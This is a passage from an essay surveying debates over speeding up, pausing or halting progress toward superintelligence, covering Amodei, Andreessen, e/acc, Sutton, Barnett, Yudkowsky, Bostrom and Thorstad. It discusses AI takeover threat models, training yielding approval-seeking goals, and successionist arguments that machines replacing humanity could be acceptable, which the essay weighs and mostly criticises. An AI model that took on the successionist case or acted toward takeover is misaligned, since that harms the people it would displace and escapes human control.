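Amodei thinks that biology lacks ingenuity more than anything else. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also come late. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one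 another, so many teams could work at once. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that it could fit a century into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

He expects this progress to prevent or cure nearly all infectious disease, cut cancer by perhaps 95%, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that these are guesses. To show that they are not outlandish, he points out that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. If that continued for a century, the death rate would fall to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13% of its present level. At that pace, the 95% cut he forecasts would take almost 150 years.

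Amodei is less confident about poverty. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year. If the population stayed constant, that would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $12,400 in ten years. He is least confident about war and tyranny. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and it makes propaganda and surveillance easier, so he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour peace or democracy.

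These benefits are very large, but a project that makes AI arrive a year sooner brings that century of medical progress forward by only one year. Amodei doesn't conclude that more people should work on speeding up AI. He writes that he and Anthropic talk mostly about risks because market forces will probably deliver most of the benefits, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks.

### Speed with safeguards

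Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy did, authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposes denying those countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would give democracies a lead of a few years, part of which they could use to build AI more carefully. His reason for going fast is therefore mainly competition between countries, rather than the benefit to patients waiting for cures.

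In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks governments to regulate the most capable AI models like aircraft. Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. But he worries more that regulators will be too slow with medicines AI helps invent than that they will miss something dangerous in them.

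Häggström still counts Amodei as an accelerationist, because Amodei insists on pushing ahead and ends the January essay with "We have no time to lose". In context, that sentence is at least partly about dealing with the risks. The label fits Anthropic's business better than Amodei's advice to governments, since the company competes to build the most capable models. If rivals would build the same systems nearly as fast, Anthropic hastens the Singularity only slightly, but the world would also lose little of the promised abundance if the company slowed down.

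### Speed without safeguards

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, opposes such controls in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can provide it forever. He wants intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until physical goods cost as little as pencils. He calls AI a "universal problem solver", and holds that slowing it will lead to deaths and that letting people die for lack of it "is a form of murder". He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. He also attacks the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, and blames it for stopping the spread of nuclear power.

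Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives that AI might end. If people who slow AI are to blame for the deaths it would have prevented, his charge of murder also applies to people who hurry it, for the deaths that more care would have prevented. Comparing the two requires an estimate of the danger, and Andreessen offers none.

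He has a better argument, based on the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. Everyone else gets about 50 times as much as they do, which suggests that markets invest too little in new technology. But innovators don't bear most of the harm either. A company whose AI killed everyone would lose only its own small part of what was destroyed. Nordhaus's figure describes how innovators and the public share the benefits and doesn't measure the size of the dangers.

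Andreessen's list of "patron saints" begins with Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon. The podcast Bankless introduces Verdon as a physicist and the founder of the AI startup Extropic. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the reasoning behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

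Jezos and bayeslord start from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and disperse more usable energy. Life does this well, and intelligent life does it better. Companies that compete for resources continue the process, so the two describe capitalism itself as a form of intelligence. They think regulators cannot steer anything so complicated with simple models and poor information. Too much regulation also makes companies more alike, and a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher implies that a population adapts more slowly when its members differ less in fitness. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by leaving the market free and speeding up its approach to a "technocapital singularity".

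One reader of the *Notes* responded with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. A process can be natural without being good. A chemist can use thermodynamics to predict which way a reaction tends to go, but not how fast it will or should go. It is also unclear why a movement is needed if the universe tends toward greater intelligence anyway.

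The appeal to Fisher has a different problem. His theorem describes a population in which the less fit leave fewer descendants and the others carry on. Competition between companies is similar, since a bad product ruins one firm and its rivals learn from the failure. But there is only one humanity, so if a mistake kills everyone, nobody is left to adapt.

### Theorems and trials

Proving unsolved theorems was part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, and by late 2026 AI was proving some that had been open for decades. For example, Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers by formulas that differ only in their plus and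 minus signs. A computer can find the determinant in a manageable number of additions and multiplications, but the proofs show that the number needed for the permanent, over ordinary numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

Medicine, unlike mathematical proof, requires laboratories, patients and permission, even where AI clearly helps. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening and raised no more false alarms than pairs of radiologists without it, who caught 73.8%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. The women had joined the trial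 in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers then had to wait about two years to see which cancers the scans had missed, which a smarter AI could not have shortened even if it had read the scans better.

| Problem | What more intelligence provides | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Open theorems | The proof and a way to check it | Very little |
| New drugs | More and better candidates | Tests in animals and people, then approval |
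| Cancer screening | Better reading of scans | Waiting for missed cancers to appear |
| Disease in poor countries | Cheaper vaccines, better planning | Money, delivery and trust |
| War and tyranny | Better plans for every side | Agreement between people who want different things |

Amodei has given very different figures for the delay in medicine. In 2024 he thought a drug that works really well could get from start to finish in about a year, since regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he says drugs typically spend seven to eight years with American and European regulators, and warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. His forecast depends on which figure applies, because ten years leave room for several one-year rounds of testing and improvement but only one round of seven or eight years.

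A shortage of places in trials weakens the case for hurrying AI, but the length of trials alone does not. If every drug spends eight years in testing, one that researchers discover a year sooner still reaches patients a year sooner. But suppose that regulators and hospitals can handle 50 new drugs a year and AI raises the number of good candidates from 50 to 500. The other 450 have to wait, so a still faster AI would mostly lengthen the queue, and patients would gain only because regulators could choose the best 50.

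In that situation, an hour spent on reforming trials may help patients more than an hour spent on AI. Amodei suggests that regulators prepare now to accept computer predictions of whether a drug is toxic, and to let researchers use existing data in place of some patients in a comparison group. Some delays could be removed without new science. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, an essay on LessWrong, cites the malaria vaccine RTS,S, which spent 23 years in clinical trials. Six of those years were due to precautions that the World Health Organization took after other regulators had approved the vaccine.

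### If machines take our place

The abundance argument for speed depends on human survival, since people must be alive to enjoy the abundance. Advocates of machine succession do not rely on survival, because they argue that a future in which machines replace humanity need not be a loss if the machines would have valuable lives. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 2000 about a Singularity that killed everyone, but the newer advocates give other reasons for it.

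Jezos and bayeslord write that their movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They think intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to spread to the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Andreessen admires them but disagrees on this point. He writes in his manifesto that machines work for people and always will.

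Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, considers it inevitable that AI or technologically enhanced people will succeed us. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
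3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but they show only that succession will happen, not that it will be good or that anyone should hurry it. To explain why people should welcome it, Sutton takes what he calls the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. He says that people can choose to see these minds as their offspring and be proud of them. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton also argues against centralised control based on fear. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

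Patel replied that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would not calmly hand over power. He compared AI to children. Parents shouldn't plan their children's lives in detail, he said, but should raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then proposed that change should be voluntary.

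Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes a utilitarian case for machine successors, but his main reason for speed is the benefit to the billions of people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) appeals to faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He has also challenged the claim that total utilitarianism favours safety. He argues that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, would leave a civilisation run by machines. Total utilitarianism has no built-in preference for humans, and machines might be conscious and far more numerous than people could ever be, so hastening AI would resemble hastening population growth. Barnett also doubts that human values deserve special trust, given how people treat animals on factory farms.

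### How good the successors would have to be

The formula for the total view shows how much this argument would change. Let k be the value of a future run by machines, as a share of the value of a human one. If safety work lowers the chance of a takeover by x, and the future lasts T years, it is worth a delay of

d = x × (1 − k) × T

If the machines feel nothing and k is 0, one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay in a billion-year future, as in Bostrom's argument. It is worth a million years if k is 0.9, and still ten years if k is 0.999999. A total utilitarian who expects a long future therefore has reason to put speed first only if the machines' future would be almost exactly as good as ours, or better.

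Nobody knows what k is, which is a reason to wait. Suppose that k is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The future after a takeover would then be worth an average of one human future, the same as if people kept control. But if ten years of research could show which value is right, people could keep control if k is 0 and hand it over if k is 2. That would raise the average to 1.5 human futures, in exchange for a delay of ten years out of a billion. This assumes that research could answer the question and that people would act on the answer.

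Barnett can reply that nobody can predictably influence what happens in a billion years, so it is better to compare near-term effects. That brings the argument back to people alive today, and for them the size of the risk matters a great deal. In a comment posted under the name MatthewJBar, he admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

The value of k depends first on whether the machines would have experiences. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves like a conscious person but feels nothing. Jezos and bayeslord say that nobody needs to worry about creating zombies, because conscious minds would outcompete them. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on LessWrong, identifies this claim as a central point of disagreement. The claim is weak because competition rewards what a mind does, so a zombie that does the same things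 as a conscious mind with the same resources is at no disadvantage. Bacteria have also been very successful for billions of years, presumably without experiences.

Conscious machines could still have miserable lives or goals that nobody should want to see fulfilled. Competition favours minds that gain resources, whether or not they are happy or kind. Forethought makes a more careful case for handing important decisions to AIs. It expects AIs eventually to make much better decisions than people on many subjects, and argues that a world that permanently adopts something close to present human values probably misses almost all its potential value. But it wants to hand decisions only to AIs that reflect on their values and are willing to revise them. If AIs are given control for this reason, developers must first learn how to build and recognise such AIs.

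People who already exist would still have moral claims even if their successors were very good. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects killing or sterilising family members to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and extends the same loyalty to humanity. People can object to the killing without sharing this loyalty, which a utilitarian may call a bias. Children gradually take over from their parents without murdering them, whereas a violent takeover by machines would kill eight billion people with plans and families, for whom death is a loss however happy the machines are.

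Succession could also happen peacefully, for instance if people chose over many generations to have fewer children or to merge with their machines. Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary allows this but rules out a takeover by force. It also rules out rushing, because people need time to learn what their successors are like before they can agree to be replaced.

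## The case for safety first and for waiting

Yudkowsky's early case for speed depended on his belief that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be good. After he gave up that belief, he still wanted a Singularity but no longer wanted to hurry it. He first put alignment ahead of speed, and two decades later he called for a worldwide halt.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky told the story in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs an argument for speed that he had worked out by 1997. Let p be the chance that life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of creating a superintelligence is then

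p × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The second part, in which life has no meaning, is zero whatever people do, so he considered only the case in which life has a meaning. He argued that people had failed to find that meaning in thousands of years, so they needed a superintelligence to find it for them. He said anyone who objected that such a mind might wipe out humanity was claiming either that this would be right or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case building it could not be wrong either.

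The flaw, as noted earlier, is that a mind can know what is right without wanting to do it. A correspondent had pointed this out in a December 1998 email, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. The correspondent wrote that some very intelligent people are wicked, so programmers should build strong moral drives into a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's own doubts began in 2000 with a smaller question. As he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realized that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to regret doing so. He began to work out what morality a programmer could give an AI as a fallback. He thought he was fixing a minor flaw in a sound theory, but for the first time he had to ask what the programmer would write.

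The Institute included safety in its official purpose from the beginning. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes at length how programmers might make an AI benevolent. But the Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Both accounts are true, because in 2001 Yudkowsky still meant to start programming as soon as he had the money, and he treated Friendly AI as insurance in case life turned out to have no meaning.

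A science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and that his plot added a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without thinking or evolving. He realised that all three limit the future to a small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. An AI of this kind needs a way to predict the results of its actions and a ranking of those results. It will work with any ranking, and better prediction does not improve the ranking. He now saw that his 1997 design, so far as it made sense at all, would have wiped out humanity without achieving anything worthwhile. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

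This removes the guarantee that a superintelligence will be good, but one still could be, since an optimisation process can also pursue a good ranking. Yudkowsky's case for stopping therefore needed a further premise about mistakes. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that until late 2002 he had never really felt that humanity could fail. He had built careful arguments for going ahead without complete knowledge, and he came to understand that the risk could have killed him however good those arguments were.

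He had also once argued that slowing down for safety would let a careless rival win. He came to think that being more careful than rivals wasn't enough, because even the most careful project in the world would kill everyone if it wasn't careful enough. He decided to say that he wasn't ready to write code, which lowered his standing among AI researchers, and to go ahead only once he knew that it was safe.

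That rule is too strict for most decisions. Yudkowsky compares building AI to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine, but waiting to build AI does more harm than standing still in a minefield, because people die every day that a cure is late. The rule makes sense if disaster is nearly certain, or on the total view, where even a very long delay does less harm than a small rise in the risk of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and cares mainly about people alive today can reasonably reject it.

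The date of the change is slightly uncertain. Yudkowsky says he no longer remembers the order of events. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the final realisation in 2003. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

MIRI changed with him, and dates its shift to alignment to around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build a community of people concerned with existential risk and good reasoning, and Yudkowsky's blog posts from those years led to the LessWrong site. In 2013 MIRI turned to the mathematical foundations of alignment, and in 2017 to research that involved more engineering. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the 2017 effort had largely failed.

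### Slow this, hasten that

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He thought that people could rarely prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is completely effective, but that they could affect how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps which one comes first.

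Solving alignment before superintelligence arrives matters more than the overall pace. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away and alignment researchers need 20 years to learn how to make it safe. If everything moves twice as fast, superintelligence arrives in five years and the safety work still takes ten. If only alignment research moves twice as fast, both are ready in ten years. If AI development moves at half speed instead, both are ready in 20. Anyone who cares mainly about existential risk should therefore judge a project by how it changes the gap between the two dates.

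Bostrom took his examples from other fields. He argued that people should develop defences against nanotechnological weapons before many governments can build the weapons, and should promote vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. He repeated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reconstructs the book's central argument and applies the principle to whether people should slow the development of superintelligence itself. According to this reconstruction, the only control methods with a chance of preventing a takeover are those that shape the machine's goals, which makes alignment the obvious thing to hasten.

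People can accept this principle and still disagree about which technologies to hasten and which to delay. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help against other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. Someone who thinks preparation reduces the dangers of superintelligence could instead put it among the technologies to delay.

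Following the advice also requires speeding up one technology without speeding up the other. This is fairly easy with vaccines and biological weapons, though some of the knowledge overlaps. It is harder with AI, because a method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it more useful, and the extra income helps pay for the next model. Even a project devoted entirely to safety can therefore do harm. If it brings alignment forward by two years, it narrows the gap when it brings superintelligence forward by one year but widens it when it brings superintelligence forward by three.

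Bostrom's doubts about bans apply less strongly to today's AI. He made an exception for technologies that need rare materials or large manufacturing plants, and companies train the most capable models on huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. An imperfectly enforced ban can also be enough. He thought it would work for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because each violation adds a little harm, but not for self-replicating machines, because a single breach could be fatal. A single breach could also be fatal with superintelligence, but a ban that held for ten years would still give alignment researchers that time to work.

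### The case for a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a complete halt to advanced AI for now. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises their proposal as a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

Ben Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, complained that he had to construct the argument for this level of alarm himself. His version was roughly that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design will probably improve itself very fast, and that its goals will then come from the vast range of possible goals, hardly any of which would keep people around and happy. Goertzel, who builds AI systems, agreed that the conclusion follows but rejected the premises.

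The premise about goals is the easiest to attack today. Developers train an AI on human writing and reward the behaviour they like, so they don't pick its goals at random. The usual reply is that they can reward only behaviour, and that many goals lead to good behaviour while people can still correct the system. A machine that has the goal of helping people and one that has the goal of getting approval may act alike until the second can get approval in some other way. This reply shows that training doesn't guarantee the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares believe disaster is nearly certain, but to establish that, one would also have to show that training almost always produces the wrong goals and that nobody would notice in time.

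Yudkowsky and Soares do not want the halt to last forever. They write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and call "now or never" a false choice. They compare hurrying to jumping off a cliff because the altitude is uncomfortable, when there are paths down the mountain.

It is less clear how the waiting would end. MIRI wants a halt until people understand these systems far better and can keep them away from careless or malicious users, but admits that regulators may find it hard to tell when that has happened. Soares suggests that researchers meanwhile work on copying human brains into computers or making people more intelligent, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Progress on these projects would be easier to judge, because anyone can see whether a patient or a copied mind is well. But in 2000 Yudkowsky expected brain copying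 to arrive 20 years after AI. A halt that depends on it could last for decades, and the treaty would have to survive many changes of government.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought this plan was very unlikely to save humanity, but more promising than any other. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer term. If governments won't agree to a halt, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Someone who thinks the risk is only moderate can support this too, since the switch has few drawbacks unless governments use it.

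### Can people slow a technology down?

Many people who feared AI rejected a slowdown because they considered it impossible. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, challenged this view in 2022 by noting that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped, sometimes out of caution and sometimes for hardly any reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. That people neglected penicillin for eleven years by accident suggests that economic forces don't make the development of a valuable technology inevitable.

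Penicillin had no rich companies racing to produce it, though, whereas AI does. Grace therefore also examined the race itself. In her example, two sides each own ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both sides own. The table gives the average result for one side:

| Chance of disaster | Choice | Other side holds back | Other side builds |
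|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build | +9 | −1 |
| None | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 50% | Build | −1 | −6 |
| 50% | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 100% | Build | −11 | −11 |
| 100% | Hold back | 0 | −10 |

If there is no danger, each side does better by building whatever the other side does, as in an ordinary arms race. If disaster is certain, holding back is always better. If the chance of disaster is 50%, each side does best by copying the other.

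With these numbers, the first change comes at 45% and the second at 90%. If q is the chance of disaster, building alone is worth 9 − 20q, which is positive only when q is below 45%. If the other side builds, building is worth −1 − 10q and holding back is worth −10, so building is the better choice until q reaches 90%. But the example counts extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, building alone stops being worthwhile at about 8%. The 90% figure stays the same, because Grace assumes that once one side builds, a second builder adds no danger.

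Between the two thresholds, a country would be glad to stop if it trusted its rival to stop as well. Agreement about the risk matters as much as trust. A government that puts the danger at 2% will build in either version of the game, and a rival that puts it at 50% may then feel forced to follow. Grace hopes that spreading good information would do much to stop countries from building, since nobody needs a treaty to avoid something they know would kill them. Countries could also adopt similar rules separately because they have similar reasons to fear losing control. Separate rules are less fragile than a single agreement, but they work only if people come to share the fear, and many who build AI don't share it.

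### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that the work moves to less cooperative countries or into secret projects. If the rules exempt national security, it moves to the military, where Bostrom expects more destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. MIRI answers that the halt must be international and that governments must enforce it. Bostrom replies that signatories might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating until a conflict starts.

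The size of data centres makes cheating harder for now. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. Such an agreement would not bind countries that refuse to take part. In 2002 he argued that in an extreme case, where inaction would probably lead to an existential catastrophe, other countries may use force against one that insists on developing a technology such as self-replicating weapons without adequate controls. The threat of force might hold a treaty together, but it could also start the war that the treaty's supporters want to avoid.

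A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose that governments ban large training runs for ten years, while better chips and algorithms double the effective computing power per dollar every year. When the ban ends, companies could train models with 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much effective computing power for the same money, and nobody would have had time to get used to the models in between. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid most of this jump by also restricting hardware and research into algorithms. But a broader ban would require governments to monitor more, and Bostrom warns that the enforcement apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism.

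He also fears that a temporary pause would become permanent. A government could postpone the launch each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Competition would probably prevent this if there were several independent developers, but not if one international body controlled them all. On the total view, a permanent ban could be as bad as extinction.

How much this matters depends on the risk that the pause removes. Suppose that a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 20%, and count a permanent ban as no better than extinction. If c is the chance that the pause never ends, it is worthwhile when

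(1 − c) × 80% > 50%, so c < 37.5%

If the pause instead cuts the risk from 10% to 4%, the limit is about 6%. People who think AI is only moderately dangerous therefore have more reason to worry that the pause would become permanent than people who think disaster is likely, who can accept a clumsy treaty. The limits are higher for anyone who thinks a long future without superintelligence would have some value.

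The remaining dangers are mostly political. If people call for a pause too early and nothing terrible happens, the public may stop listening. A campaign could also lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers, or turn some of its own supporters violent. But Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign might win more money for safety work as a compromise. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so supporters of a pause can use his list to see what to guard against, but not to judge whether a pause would do more harm than good.

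The dangers also vary with the kind of pause:

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | Leads last only months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | A political decision | Work moves abroad or to the military |
| Many governments agree on a ban | A joint decision | It may become permanent |

Bostrom finds the first kind the most attractive because it needs no new authorities and ends by itself. For the same reasons, it can't last the years or decades that Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment needs.

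### Making a system safe before it exists

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised another difficulty in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected a full solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that waited for a solution would be unlikely to finish first. Another commenter answered that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Researchers could study possible designs to learn from them without trying to build them.

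MIRI's history partly supports Legg. Its researchers worked on alignment for well over a decade, mostly without advanced systems to study, and were disappointed with the results. MIRI concludes instead that the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time. It thinks most other alignment researchers either work on something other than the central difficulties or assume them away.

Legg's objection was stronger in 2008, when nobody had anything close to AGI. Researchers now have very capable models to study, so the objection is a reason not to halt today only if the next models would teach them something that current ones can't. Bostrom thinks they would, since he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mistake with a real superintelligence can't be corrected afterwards.

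Both sides need to know how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. If they apply well, researchers can learn a great deal from today's models during a pause. If they don't, researchers have to study systems closer to superintelligence, and they can't tell from tests on earlier models when they have come too close. In that case, the best plan may be to advance in small steps and study each system thoroughly before building the next. This is slower than the present race but faster than a halt, and it works only if developers can stop when they find a problem.

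## The charge that the Singularity is a distraction

People who want to hurry superintelligence and people who want to halt it agree that it deserves a great deal of attention. Critics who call the Singularity a distraction disagree, for three reasons. Some think it is too unlikely or too remote to plan around. Others think it draws attention, money and talented people away from existing problems, or that expecting it makes people passive or uncritical. Someone can accept one complaint and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each.

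### "Many more centuries or millennia"

In his 2008 post *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life on the Singularity. The most important was that researchers would first have to answer much easier questions, which they couldn't yet do. He had the same reason for not spending his life on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. His second reason was that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one.

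He also thought that a few people should work on the Singularity, just as a few should worry about asteroids, but that enough clever people were already doing so. He distrusted visions of a long and glorious future, partly because of the Doomsday Argument, which holds that we are unlikely to be among the very first of a vast number of humans. From his own experience of AI research, he thought the field was exciting but had a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away.

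Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it would take a long time. Astronomers know enough about what it takes to make a star from hydrogen to rule out a clever shortcut, but nobody understood AI that well. He added that powered flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away, or impossible, when they were five years away. This is a good answer to a confident guess of centuries, but it doesn't support an early date either, including 2010, which Yudkowsky had once set as his target.

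Aaronson's guess at how long the Singularity would take now looks much too long. In November 2026, AI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the problem he had used to show how far out of reach some questions are. His argument that enough people were already working on the Singularity doesn't depend on the date, though. It implied only that he could do more good elsewhere, not that the Singularity was unimportant.

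Ten years before Aaronson's post, the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from people who thought seriously about future technology. Several of them expected greater-than-human intelligence but doubted that it would transform the world in weeks. Hanson considered an engineer who makes himself 1% smarter, uses the extra intelligence to do it again, and so on without limit. This works only if each step is as easy as the last. People usually make the easiest improvements first, so students and factory workers improve more slowly as they go on. Computers had made chip designers far more capable, but chips weren't improving any faster, because the designs had become harder too.

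The philosopher Max More, a leading Extropian, pointed out that the world's billions of human-level minds have not yet made a smarter one. A much faster mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether a superintelligence would take over, since very intelligent people don't always seek power, and he gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

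These are mostly objections to a sudden Singularity. More allowed that large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. If they take decades, building superintelligence could still matter more than any other human effort, but people would have more time to notice mistakes and less reason to abandon all other work.

### Whether intelligence keeps compounding

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improving machines will then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In Bostrom's much faster model in *Superintelligence*, intelligence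 first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

Such curves can fit past data well and still make wrong predictions. In 1960 three researchers fitted one to the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about eight billion.

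Thorstad thinks that so extraordinary a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth in intelligence to slow:

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth does not speed up, the whole process is only ten times as fast.
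- **Physics sets limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if they take too much power.
- **More computing power brings smaller gains in performance.** Exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

Chalmers's argument that the Singularity is possible depends on growth not slowing too soon. He holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 73 generations are enough for a thousandfold gain. But if each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the last (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level, so even a small repeated shortfall can prevent an intelligence explosion.

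Chalmers supports his claim by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing machines. Both objections are fair. One early success can't show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations.

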